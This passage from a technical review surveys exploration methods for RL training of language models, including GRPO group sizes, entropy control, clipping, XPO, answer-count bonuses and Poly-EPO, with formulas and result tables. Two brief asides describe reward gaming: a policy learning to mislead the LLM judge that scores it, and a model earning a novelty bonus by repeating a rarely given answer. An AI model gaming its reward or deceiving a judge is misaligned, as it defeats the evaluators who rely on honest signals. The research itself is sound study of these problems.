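With 32 problems per batch and a budget of about a million responses, a trainer can make either 2,048 updates with groups of 16 responses per problem or 64 updates with groups of 512. In experiments on three models, using about 120,000 GPU-hours, training with small groups brought quick improvement that then levelled off, while training with larger groups kept improving the models for longer. The best group size therefore rose with the budget, but only up to a point. In one set of runs, groups of 512 remained best even when the researchers tried groups of up to 2,048. On harder problems, the best size levelled off earlier.

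Larger groups mainly made success more reliable on problems that the starting model solved 30–60% of the time. On problems that it solved at most once in 16 attempts, they increased coverage, meaning that the model solved more of these problems at least once.

Drawing more samples doesn't by itself keep the policy varied. He and colleagues compared groups of 4, 8 and 16 samples and found almost no difference in how entropy changed. Larger groups gave better test results in about the same training time, but used more GPUs. The benefit must therefore have come from a better learning signal rather than higher entropy.

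#### Giving hard problems a larger share

A trainer can also divide the same number of samples unevenly. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of two questions that would normally get 8 responses each, where the easier one gets 4 instead and the harder one gets 12. If the policy solves them 50% and 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success on the harder question rises from 34% to 46%, while the chance that the easier question produces both right and wrong answers falls from 99% to 88%. The expected number of questions with both right and wrong answers stays at about 1.33, so the benefit depends on whether the policy gains more from a mixed set of answers to the harder question than to the easier one.

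Dividing the sampling budget unevenly among prompts often seems to help. In *Knapsack RL* (2025), it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score from 39.8 to 45.5 when the budget was only 1,024 responses per batch. Overall, it matched standard GRPO given about twice the compute.

*DRIFT* (2026) takes the opposite approach and concentrates full GRPO updates on problems with success rates between 0.2 and 0.8, where at least 83% of groups contain both right and wrong answers. This wastes fewer samples but leaves out the problems where a first success would add most to coverage.

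### Bringing unsolved problems within reach

If the policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, a group of 512 attempts will contain a success 0.05% of the time. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems with almost no chance of a success in the group the "dead zone". Its method starts the model partway through a reference solution and lets it finish. A controller raises the success rate to a chosen target by adjusting how much of the solution to reveal.

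In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) use a few complete solutions from a teacher instead. They first sample up to 256 responses to each training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs before its first success. Problems that take 33 to 256 attempts are at the "frontier", and those it never solves are "beyond" it. They pick ten frontier problems and ten just beyond, obtain worked solutions from a teacher and train the model to imitate them. They then run ordinary GRPO on a mix of hard problems and enough solvable ones to provide a signal. They run this cycle three times, sampling again each time because the frontier moves as the model improves.

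On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, the method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the five starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The number of test problems that the models failed to solve in 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350 across the five models. Training made 226 of the original 538 solvable, so 38 other problems must have gone from solved to unsolved.

| Model and test | Starting pass@256 | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
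|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 73.6 | 55.4 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 91.7 | 96.4 | 94.8 |

On MATH500, Qwen3-8B did better on a single attempt after ordinary RLVR (46.2%) than after the curriculum (34.4%). The comparison also can't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of the problem selection, because the ordinary runs had neither. The results show that a small amount of outside help can extend coverage, but not that reward training found the new methods by sampling.

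### Entropy bonuses

Larger groups and easier starting points supply successes to learn from, but the policy can still narrow as it learns from them. An entropy bonus opposes this directly by adding policy entropy H to the training objective:

average reward + λ · H

The coefficient λ sets how much weight the entropy bonus gets relative to the reward. The bonus depends only on how evenly the policy spreads its probability over next tokens, not on whether a response is new or correct.

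In an early test, He and colleagues compared coefficients of 0.001 and 0.005. The larger one prevented entropy collapse more effectively and gave better test results. They later tried five values from 0.0001 to 0.01 on another model, and none kept entropy stable. With the four largest, which included both earlier values, entropy eventually shot up and the model broke down. With the smallest, entropy still fell towards zero.

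The right coefficient also depends on the data. Two runs used the same coefficient, 0.001, on different sets of mathematics problems, and entropy steadily fell in one and rose in the other. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that combining an entropy bonus with a KL penalty gave the best results on easy problems, where collapse was the main danger, but made training unstable on hard ones, where rewards were rare.

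He and colleagues therefore adjust the coefficient during training. They set a target entropy of 0.2, then after each step raise the coefficient by 0.005 if entropy is below the target and lower it if entropy is above. The bonus applies only while entropy is at or below the target. This kept entropy from collapsing and improved test results, although entropy remained unstable when they made four updates from each batch. They suspect that the bonus, which covers the whole vocabulary, also raises the probability of tokens that make no sense.

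Making only one update from each batch is a simpler way to slow the collapse. He and colleagues found that with two or four updates, the model learned faster at first, but entropy fell much faster and the final results were worse. Reusing responses is tempting because generating them takes up most of the time, and extra updates add little. In one set of runs, 1,000 steps took 116 hours with one update per batch and 118 hours with four.

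### Raising the clipping limit

When a trainer does make several updates from one batch, GRPO and PPO limit how far each can move the policy. They track the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it:

r = π_new / π_old

The standard limits on the ratio are 0.8 and 1.2. If a token has a positive advantage and its ratio exceeds 1.2, it stops contributing to the update. A token with a probability of 0.01 can therefore rise only to about 0.012 before its own reward stops increasing it. A token at 0.9 never reaches the upper limit, because its probability would have to be 1.08. Hao and colleagues confirmed that clipping mostly affects unlikely tokens, including those in correct answers, which would otherwise raise entropy.

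DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, slows the collapse in entropy by raising only the upper limit, usually to 1.28. It also removes the KL penalty and excludes groups in which all the answers are right or all are wrong. Hao and colleagues found that loosening the lower limit speeds up the collapse, because training can then further suppress unlikely tokens in wrong answers.

The best upper limit varies between runs. In experiments by He and colleagues, limits of 1.25 and 1.265 prevented collapse and improved test results, but at DAPO's recommended 1.28, entropy rose sharply and performance was poor. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied the same setting with DAPO in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 32.3% at the standard limit of 1.2 and peaked at 40.6% at 1.26. Wang and colleagues tried much higher limits on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At 1.4 and 1.5, the model averaged about 47%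 over seven mathematics tests, compared with 51.6% for plain GRPO.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Raising the clipping limit lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens grow. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, proposed by Cui and colleagues, instead limit updates on the tokens that reduce entropy most. To score each sampled token, both methods subtract the batch averages from its log-probability and advantage, then multiply the results. The score is high for likely tokens in right answers and unlikely tokens in wrong ones, the two combinations that lower entropy. Clip-Cov leaves a small random share of the high-scoring tokens out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-scoring tokens in the update but adds a KL penalty that discourages large changes to their probabilities.

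Cui and colleagues published these results for Qwen2.5-32B in verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for a training library:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 84.2 | 45.8 |
| Raised upper limit | 35.6 | 22.3 | 77.2 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 84.6 | 52.2 |

KL-Cov gained about 15 points over GRPO on each AIME test, and its entropy stayed more than ten times as high after GRPO's levelled off. On AIME 2024, the raised limit did almost as well, so that gain is little evidence that the covariance score in particular helps. KL-Cov's advantage over the raised limit is clearer on AIME 2025 and on MATH-500, where the raised limit lowered the score by seven points. On the 7-billion-parameter model, KL-Cov's average gain over GRPO was only 2.0 points.

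Other groups found smaller or less consistent gains. In tests by Wang and colleagues on three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, KL-Cov beat GRPO by 0.6 to 0.8 points on average. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) found that KL-Cov beat GRPO by 4.0 points on a 7-billion-parameter model but was 1.1 points worse on a 3-billion-parameter one.

The two methods also depend on how well covariance identifies the tokens that reduce entropy. Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between the covariance estimate and changes in token entropy. Yu and colleagues found that covariance correctly indicated whether entropy rose or fell between checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases. However, they calculated it from logit changes that had already happened, so their result tests the mathematics more than the ability to predict an update's effect in advance.

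### How much entropy is right

To find out how much entropy helps, a researcher needs a method that can hold it at different levels. SCOPE-RL, the method of Wang and colleagues, does this with extra right answers. These make up less than 2% of the batch, and their temperature depends on the difference between the target entropy H₀ and the current entropy H:

T = 1 + H₀ − H, kept between 0.8 and 1.2

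If the target entropy is 0.5 and entropy has fallen to 0.4, the method samples the extra answers at a temperature of 1.1, and reinforcing them raises entropy again. When the researchers fixed the temperature at 1 or also included wrong answers, entropy collapsed and the gain over GRPO disappeared.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four different targets:

| Training run | Average of seven mathematics tests | AIME 2025 alone |
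|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no entropy control | 51.60 | 11.0 |
| Target 0.25 | 53.00 | 11.3 |
| Target 0.50 | 54.84 | 18.9 |
| Target 0.75 | 53.45 | 15.1 |
| Target 1.00 | 53.13 | 15.6 |

The scores rise up to a target of 0.50 and then fall. The position of the peak is uncertain because nearly 60% of the gain from 0.25 to 0.50 comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions. The evidence that avoiding collapse helped is stronger, because the scores are higher than GRPO's at all four targets. Entropy control may also have preserved coverage. On AIME 2024, a Qwen2.5-7B model solved 24 of 30 problems within 1,024 attempts before training, 22 after GRPO and 26 after SCOPE-RL.

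#### Entropy explosion

Wu and colleagues studied what happens when entropy rises too far. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO and its raised clipping limit, entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80. Accuracy improved until about step 100, then levelled off while entropy stayed high and erratic. The policy had become more random without trying a wider range of approaches, and the words at which it was most uncertain had become less varied. Early in training these included "wait" and "perhaps", which often introduce a change of direction, but later they were mostly formulaic words such as "so" and "let".

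Most of the rise in entropy came from responses with negative advantage. On a hard problem, most answers are wrong, and penalising their likely tokens spreads probability over many alternatives, few of them good. To counter this, Wu and colleagues replace the group's mean reward with a quantile, which for right-or-wrong rewards is always 0 or 1.

With the quantile set at 0.4, the baseline is 0 when at most 60% of the answers are right, and 1 when more are right. If 2 of 8 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +2.31 and each wrong one gets zero, whereas GRPO would give +1.73 to the right answers and −0.58 to the wrong ones. If 7 of 8 are right, the wrong answer gets −3.02 and the right ones get zero. Training therefore reinforces rare successes on hard problems without penalising the failures, and penalises the remaining mistakes on easy problems without further reinforcing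 the usual solution. About 80% of responses get zero advantage. The method stabilised entropy and raised pass@1 on several models, but pass@16 stayed about the same, so the gain was mainly in reliability rather than coverage.

#### Near-zero entropy without failure

Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on the same 8,000 problems. One of them, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training but still scored 61.0% on MATH500 with a 3-billion-parameter model and 71.0% with a 7-billion-parameter one. GRPO scored 63.8% and 71.8%, respectively.

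Clip-Cov, which aims to prevent entropy collapse, had the best average accuracy of the six at 3 billion parameters, although its final entropy was among the lowest. At 7 billion parameters, its MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Responses grew until they reached the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95% to 1%. Once almost every response failed, the groups contained too few differences in reward for the model to recover.

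The results for the 7-billion-parameter model show that single-attempt accuracy can hide a loss of variety in correct strategies. The last column estimates how much of the original variety each model kept, based on a language model's classifications, which the researchers checked against human labels.

| Method | MATH500, one attempt | MATH500, pass@64 | Variety of strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
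| Starting model | 36.0 | 94.8 | 100 |
| GRPO | 71.8 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 77.2 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| KL-Cov | 68.6 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 71.0 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

GTPO was almost as accurate as GRPO on a single attempt, but it had the lowest pass@64 and kept the fewest strategies. The 3-billion-parameter results show the same pattern, with a pass@64 of 85.6% for GTPO and 93.0% for GRPO. Near-zero entropy therefore did little harm to single-attempt accuracy, but the model solved fewer problems when given repeated attempts. The study used a single model family and trained each model only once per method, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

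### What entropy measures

Yu and colleagues explain these mismatches by splitting entropy according to whether the response is right. If p is the probability of a right response, the entropy of whole responses is

H = h(p) + p · H_right + (1 − p) · H_wrong

Here h(p) is the uncertainty about whether the response will be right, and H_right and H_wrong measure the variety within each group.

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, using two right responses equally often, and spreads its failures evenly over 100 wrong ones. Its entropy is 3.34 nats. If training raises its success rate to 95% and the responses within each group stay equally likely, entropy falls by two thirds, to 1.09, even though the model has lost no variety among its right responses. If the success rate instead stays at 50% but the model stops giving one of the right responses, it loses all of that variety, yet entropy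 falls by only 10%, to 3.00.

Training logs usually report average token entropy, which also mixes right and wrong responses. In all 12 trained models, token entropy was higher in wrong responses than in right ones, and 10 of the 12 differences were statistically clear in comparisons of responses to the same questions. A model that makes fewer mistakes therefore tends to have lower average entropy, even if it keeps all its strategies. Even among right responses, entropy reflects differences in both method and wording.

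A trainer can still use entropy as a warning. A steep early fall means the policy will soon produce few different responses to learn from, and a sudden rise may mean it is producing nonsense. The trainer needs to count the strategies in the model's correct answers or measure pass@k to find out whether it has kept useful alternatives. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, methods that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across six methods for the smaller model and 1.00 across five for the larger one.

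## Rewarding new answers and new strategies

Higher temperatures, larger groups and entropy control add variety without specifying what should vary. Directed exploration needs a definition of what counts as new. A response can be new because the starting model would rarely write it, it ends in an answer the model has rarely given, it produces unusual activity inside the network, or it follows a different strategy.

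### Optimism in preference learning

XPO, the algorithm introduced in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, adds one term to the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of responses in which a person or a preference model preferred one, y⁺, to the other, y⁻. It minimises

−Σ log σ( β · log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β · log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The loss falls when the policy makes the preferred response more likely, relative to the reference model, and the other one less likely. XPO adds

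α · Σ log π(ỹ)

where each ỹ is a response sampled from the reference model and α sets the strength of exploration. Since training minimises the total, the extra term lowers the probability of what the reference model usually writes, unless the preference data support it. The probability this frees goes to other responses.

This is a form of optimism, the principle behind UCB, which treats an uncertain option as if it were as good as the evidence allows. For the best policy under a KL penalty,

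β · log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] = r(y) − V

where r(y) is the reward and V is the value of the prompt, a number that is the same for every response to it. If the policy gives a familiar response a lower probability while that response's reward stays the same, V must be higher. The policy then acts as if the prompt had better responses than the familiar ones. Either it does, or the policy finds out that it doesn't when it tries them.

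XPO also changes how response pairs are sampled, drawing one response from the current policy and one from the reference model, whereas online DPO draws both from the current policy. When both come from the current policy, the algorithm can fail to explore if β is small, even if the reference model has good coverage.

#### What the guarantee assumes

To get within ε of the best achievable score, XPO needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to

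C_cov · log|Π| / ε²

where |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent. C_cov measures how well a single fixed distribution could cover the responses of all those policies. If a prompt has only two possible responses, choosing between them at random covers everything and C_cov is at most 2, however rarely the reference model gives the better one. Passive exploration can need exponentially many rounds in 1/β in that same case.

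The proof assumes that the model can represent the best policy, that no policy's probabilities differ from the reference model's by more than a fixed factor, and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, the chance of preferring one response over another depends only on the difference in their rewards. The bound on the error grows with exp(2R), where R is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 7 when R is 1 and about 22,000 when R is 5. The proof also assumes that the algorithm finds the exact minimum of its loss in every round. However, the loss is not convex, and it probably becomes harder to minimise as β shrinks, which is where exploration should help most.

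The result also requires that the same action in a given state always lead to the same next state, as it does when a token extends a text. In dialogue, what the model writes doesn't determine the user's reply, and according to the paper, the DPO loss probably doesn't suit such settings without further changes.

The experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with the extra term (XPO) and without it (DPO). XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2% on Arena-Hard, two tests of chat quality, compared with 27.3% and 24.9% for DPO. On grade-school mathematics, XPO scored 76.0% and DPO 72.9%. However, the paper reports that chat win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, which is more than XPO gained on either chat test.

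#### Bonuses that favour the reference model

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* argues that the theory behind two related methods, SELM and VPO, doesn't produce optimism. In that theory, the trainer fits a reward model to the preferences and gives it a bonus for rewards under which some policy could score highly, after paying the KL penalty. With the usual KL penalty, that highest score is

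β · log( average of exp(r(y)/β) over responses y from the reference model )

The policy trained on these rewards satisfies r(y) = β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], up to a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the average gives the sum of π(y) over all responses, which is 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the bonus has no effect on the policy.

The bonus does harm with other penalties. Under forward KL, it becomes the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over the reference model's responses, which is highest when the policy copies the reference model. If the reference model gives two responses with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the bonus is 0 for a policy that does the same and −0.37 for one that gives both equally often. This happens because the bonus includes the penalty, which a policy can avoid only by staying close to the reference model.

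This doesn't refute XPO, because the paper classes the term that XPO actually adds to the loss as a special case of its own proposal, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB). GEB makes the reward inside the bonus depend on the reference probability, which cancels the pull. With the usual KL penalty, this leads to simple terms such as the average of −π(y) or 1/π(y) over the reference model's responses. In practice, GEB needs no extra samples and applies the term only to rejected responses, so that it doesn't make preferred ones less likely.

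The paper compared three versions of GEB with DPO and XPO on two models, measuring how often the trained model's responses beat the original model's. On Mistral, DPO won 78.4% of comparisons, XPO 79.7% and GEB 79.7% to 81.0%. On Llama 3, the figures were 73.1%, 72.4% and 74.3% to 75.0%, so XPO did slightly worse than DPO, which explores passively. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO scored 25.7%, while the three versions of GEB scored 24.9%, 26.1% and 28.3%. The chat differences are again no larger than the variation between seeds noted in the XPO experiment.

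GEB made the policy sample more responses that the reference model would rarely write, but the wording hardly became more varied. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.270 under DPO and between 0.269 and 0.274 under GEB. All the scores for XPO and GEB measure the quality of a typical response, not pass@k.

### Counting final answers

UCB relies on counts, but almost every full response is unique. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, avoid this problem by counting final answers instead. They treat equivalent expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5, as the same answer. Even over many samples, their models gave fewer than 50 different answers per mathematics question on average.

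By counting distinct answers, they also found that training reduced variety on problems the model had never solved. They compared all the responses a model produced during GRPO training with an equal number from the untrained model. The model in training solved questions faster at first but eventually solved fewer, and it gave fewer distinct answers to the questions still unsolved. GRPO gets no signal from those questions, so the loss of variety must have spread from other questions, through the kind of interference that Nguyen and colleagues measured.

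The UCB version adds a bonus to each response's advantage:

bonus = c · min( 1, 1/√N )

Here N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question during training, and c is 0.1 or 0.2 depending on the model. The gradient calculation excludes the tokens of the final answer, because otherwise the model could earn the bonus by reasoning as usual and then writing an unusual answer at the end.

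#### Why the plain bonus needed changing

The plain bonus helped the models solve more training questions but did not reliably improve test scores. Song and colleagues suspect that it sends the model back to wrong answers too often. UCB is designed for noisy rewards, where an option may be worth trying several times. In mathematics, one check is enough to tell whether an answer is right, but the plain bonus still gives some reward to a wrong answer the fiftieth time it appears.

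They therefore subtract a baseline, so that the signal can be negative. UCB-Mean subtracts the average bonus of the other responses in the group. UCB-Con subtracts a constant. A separate method, which they call Batch, ignores history and penalises a response by the share of the group's other responses that repeat its answer:

penalty = −(number of other responses with the same answer) / (group size)

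Suppose the model has given three different answers to a problem 50, 9 and 1 times. These totals include the current group of eight responses, in which the answers appear 6, 1 and 1 times. The table shows the signals before they are multiplied by c.

| Times seen | Copies in this group | Plain UCB | UCB-Mean | UCB-Con (constant 0.5) | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 0.14 | −0.15 | −0.36 | −0.625 |
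| 9 | 1 | 0.33 | +0.07 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.83 | +0.50 | 0 |

UCB-Mean still encourages the answer seen nine times, because it is rarer than most of this group. UCB-Con discourages any answer seen more than four times. On the easier of their two main training sets, Song and colleagues set the constant to 1, so the method gave no bonus for a first appearance and only penalised repetition.

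The bonuses are small compared with GRPO's advantages. With c at 0.2, the newest answer gets +0.10 from UCB-Con, while a wrong answer in a group with one success gets −0.38 from GRPO. The bonus therefore matters most when all eight answers are wrong and GRPO provides no signal. When all eight are right, UCB-Mean and UCB-Con switch the bonus off because it would push the model away from the right answer.

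The reason the constant helps is unclear. Song and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting the same number from every response's signal doesn't change a policy-gradient update in expectation. The benefit may come from using only eight samples, or from the exception for groups in which every response is correct.

#### Results for one attempt and for 32

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on an easy and a medium set of problems and tested each model on four mathematics benchmarks. The table shows their results averaged over the four combinations of model and training set, with three random seeds for each.

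| Method | Pass@1, best checkpoint | Pass@1, end of training | Pass@32, best checkpoint | Pass@32, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.9 | 29.8 | 55.0 | 48.3 |
| Plain UCB | 30.7 | 30.1 | 55.2 | 49.4 |
| UCB-Mean | 31.4 | 31.2 | 54.7 | 49.4 |
| UCB-Con | 32.5 | 32.0 | 55.0 | 49.4 |
| Batch | 31.8 | 31.5 | 54.9 | 51.0 |

With a single attempt, UCB-Con did best, scoring about two points above GRPO at the end of training. With 32 attempts, the best checkpoints from every method performed practically the same. Long training reduced coverage under every method. The bonuses only slowed this decline, and stopping early would have preserved more coverage than any of them did.

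UCB-Con's historical bonus doesn't require variety within a group, because a model could earn it by writing eight copies of whichever answer it has given least often. Under Batch's penalty, a model could give the same eight distinct answers in every epoch and never find a new one. As these differences suggest, UCB-Con solved more training questions, while Batch ended with better pass@32. Batch mostly added variety among wrong answers. On questions the model had not solved, eight responses contained 5.4 distinct answers, compared with 4.8 under GRPO. On solved questions, both gave about 2.3.

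Exploration made the largest difference when Llama trained on 996 questions that it had failed in all 512 initial attempts, helping it find more of the answers. But training on those questions didn't meaningfully improve test scores under any method.

#### When counting answers can save effort

Counting answers reduces the search only if learning about one response carries over to others that end in the same answer. Song and colleagues prove this with a bandit that has K levers, which stand for full responses, and far fewer outcomes, m, which stand for answers. If nothing carries over, in the worst case the learner has to try a number of levers proportional to K. If seeing an outcome once identifies every lever that leads to it, the reward lost over T rounds grows only as √(m · T · log T), as if there were just m levers.

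Real models are in between. If one response in 1,000 leads to the right answer and nothing carries over from wrong answers, the learner needs about 1,000 tries on average to find it. If wrong answers let it rule out 90% of all responses, the bound falls to 100.

The approach also works only when a program can compare answers and there are few enough possible answers that they recur. It has no obvious equivalent for an essay, a long proof or a conversation, where almost every outcome is different.

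### Novelty inside the network

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty without counting anything. As a language model reads a text, each token produces a long list of numbers in the network's last layer, the hidden state. They average these lists over a response, shorten the result by a random projection and treat it as a vector h that summarises the response. Its novelty compared with earlier responses h₁, h₂ and so on is

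novelty = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

The matrix Σ measures how strongly earlier responses point in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps Σ invertible. Suppose h has two numbers, λ is 1 and the first three responses were all (2, 0). Then Σ has 13 and 1 on its diagonal. A fourth response at (2, 0) has a novelty of 4/13 = 0.31, while one at (0, 2) has a novelty of 4. In linear regression, the same formula bounds the error of a prediction at h, so it serves the same purpose as 1/√N does for counts.

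#### Choosing which responses to check

Tuyls and colleagues first tested the measure on finished models, without training them further. They generated a large pool of responses to each question, usually 6,400, picked one at random and then repeatedly added the response most novel relative to those already chosen. They counted how many responses a program had to check before it found a correct one. This method reduces the number of checks but not the number of responses generated, so it is useful mainly when checking takes a lot of resources.

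For Qwen2.5-14B, the selection improved efficiency by more than 50% over random choice on four tasks in mathematics and programming. Stronger models gained more, and the gains were largest on hard questions. The weakest models gained nothing or got worse, presumably because their hidden states capture the differences between responses less well. In a test on generated protein sequences, the method found a plausible sequence after 6.7 checks on average, compared with 240 for random choice. These checks used a structure-prediction program, whereas real checks would need laboratory work.

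The method failed when the pool was sampled at a temperature of 1.5. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent text looks novel in the hidden states but is no more likely to contain a right answer.

They also tried using novelty to guide the choice of each token, so that the model wouldn't need a large pool. On the 200 hardest solvable questions of a mathematics test, this method solved fewer problems than ordinary sampling when allowed only a few attempts, and it solved more only after roughly 500 to 650 attempts. It also needs at least one extra pass through the network for every token.

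#### Adding novelty to the reward

During training, Tuyls and colleagues add 0.01 times each response's novelty to its reward, measuring novelty only against the other seven responses in the GRPO group. Σ now includes the response itself, which keeps the novelty between 0 and 1. They give no bonus when all eight responses are wrong, because giving one lowered performance. Counting answers supplies most of its signal in such groups.

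Under GRPO, the bonus has most of its influence on problems that the model has already solved. When half the group is right, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so the bonus can change a response's advantage by at most about 0.02. When all eight responses are right, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation scales up even a small difference. If seven right responses have a novelty of 0.2 and one has 0.6, the unusual one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single right response among seven wrong ones. The method may therefore work more by preserving rarer solutions to easy problems than by finding new solutions to hard ones. Preserving those solutions would counter the overtraining that Chen and colleagues describe.

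They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three mathematics tasks with three seeds each. With few attempts per question, training with the novelty bonus and training with GRPO both improved on the starting model, though the bonus helped slightly less than methods that don't reward novelty. With many attempts, GRPO fell below the starting model, while training with the bonus matched or beat the starting model. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO model did in 256. Across the three tasks, GRPO needed 3.2 to 13.4 times as many attempts to solve as many problems.

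Another baseline gives correct responses a larger reward when the current policy was unlikely to produce them. It needed 2.1 to 4.1 times as many attempts as the novelty bonus to match its coverage at 256 attempts, though it was slightly better on AIME 2024 with fewer than 64 attempts. The AIME results are a little too high for every method, because Tuyls and colleagues used the same 30 questions to choose the checkpoint and to test it.

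Each training step took 1.37 times as long as under GRPO, because the starting model had to process every response to produce the hidden states. Training with a KL penalty already includes this step, so adding the bonus would take almost no extra time.

### Variety by strategy

A new answer can come from an old strategy, and two responses with different hidden states may use the same reasoning. Methods that target strategies directly need a way to recognise them. Poly-EPO uses a second language model as a judge, while Strategy-Guided Exploration has the policy generate a description of its strategy before it acts.

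#### Scoring sets of responses

For each problem, Poly-EPO samples eight responses, and the judge groups them by reasoning strategy in a single call. The algorithm then forms every possible set of n responses and scores each set as

score = (share of responses that are right) × (number of distinct strategies / n)

A response's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it minus the average score of all sets. Training otherwise works as in GRPO.

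Suppose seven of the eight responses are right and use method A, while the eighth uses method B and is wrong. With sets of four, a set of only A responses scores 1 × 1/4 = 0.25, and a set that includes the B response scores 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375. The average over all sets is 0.3125, so the B response gets an advantage of +0.0625 and each A response gets −0.009. The update therefore makes a wrong response more likely because it uses a different method, whereas GRPO would give that response an advantage of −2.65. If the B response had been right, its advantage under the set-based score would have been +0.125.

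Orney and colleagues argue that adding a diversity bonus to the reward can't do this reliably. If the bonus is λ times a novelty score between 0 and 1, a wrong response gets a positive advantage only when its novelty exceeds the group's average by more than p/λ, where p is the share of right responses. With λ at 0.5 and p at 0.6, the novelty score would have to exceed the average by more than 1.2, which is impossible. Multiplying the reward by the novelty score instead keeps an incentive to try new methods on problems the model usually solves.

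The same multiplication removes the incentive on problems the model never solves. If all eight responses are wrong, every set scores zero and every advantage is zero, as in GRPO. Poly-EPO can reinforce a promising wrong response only when another response in the group is correct.

Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on about 53,000 mathematics problems with Poly-EPO, with GRPO, and with GRPO plus an additive bonus from the same judge. On six tests, Poly-EPO's advantage in coverage grew with the number of attempts and reached up to 20%. The model without this training overtook both versions of GRPO at as few as 32 attempts. Poly-EPO also did as well as or better than the others when the most common answer among many samples was taken as final, although its samples agreed with one another less. This scoring method credits only one answer per problem, so the variety did more than give the model extra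 chances to guess correctly.

The number of strategies among correct responses rose throughout Poly-EPO training and fell under GRPO after about 200 steps. This is weaker evidence than the coverage results, because the judge that counted the strategies also supplied the classifications used to compute the training reward. Orney and colleagues acknowledge that a policy might learn to mislead the judge, and that clustering will become harder as responses grow longer.

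The number of strategies a model is credited with depends on how a strategy is defined. In one of the synthetic tasks used to test Poly-EPO, the model had to find numbers x and y that satisfy an equation such as y = x² + 3x + 7. Solutions with different values of x counted as different strategies, even though a model that substitutes x = 1, then x = 2, then x = 3 uses the same method each time. Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO by this measure and by a judge's count on a multiplication task.

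#### Naming a strategy before acting

*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* presents Strategy-Guided Exploration (SGE), a method for training agents on tasks with several steps, where the possible action sequences are unlimited and counting outcomes isn't practical. Before each action, the agent writes a short description of what it will try. SGE samples this description at a higher temperature than the reasoning and action that follow. This varies the strategy, which can change the outcome, without adding errors to the execution.

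In one task, a phone-using agent had to create a text file, which meant changing the file type in a drop-down menu. Across 16 ordinary samples, the agent mostly tapped slightly different points on the file name. With SGE, it tapped several parts of the dialogue box, including the menu.

SGE also reuses earlier attempts. After a failure, the prompts for some later attempts at the same task include the failed strategy and an instruction to criticise it and propose another. After a success, some prompts include the successful strategy as inspiration. SGE still rewards the model only for completing the task, so it needs neither a novelty bonus nor a judge.

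The paper tested SGE on writing code, operating a phone, rearranging objects in a simulated home and calling software tools. The baselines also wrote a strategy before acting, so the comparison isolates the effect of the mixed temperatures and the reuse of earlier strategies. The table gives single-attempt success on tasks not used in training, averaged over three seeds.

| Environment | Before training | GRPO | SGE |
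|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 13.5 | 22.0 | 29.2 |
| Phone control | 16.7 | 21.9 | 36.7 |
| Household tasks | 42.6 | 46.0 | 60.8 |
| Software tools | 47.8 | 49.3 | 66.6 |

These are the largest single-attempt gains of any method in this section, though these tasks are also the ones where trying a different action gives the most information. On the coding problems used in training, the starting model solved 69% within 2,048 attempts. After SGE, it solved 73% in a single attempt, compared with 64% for the best baseline.

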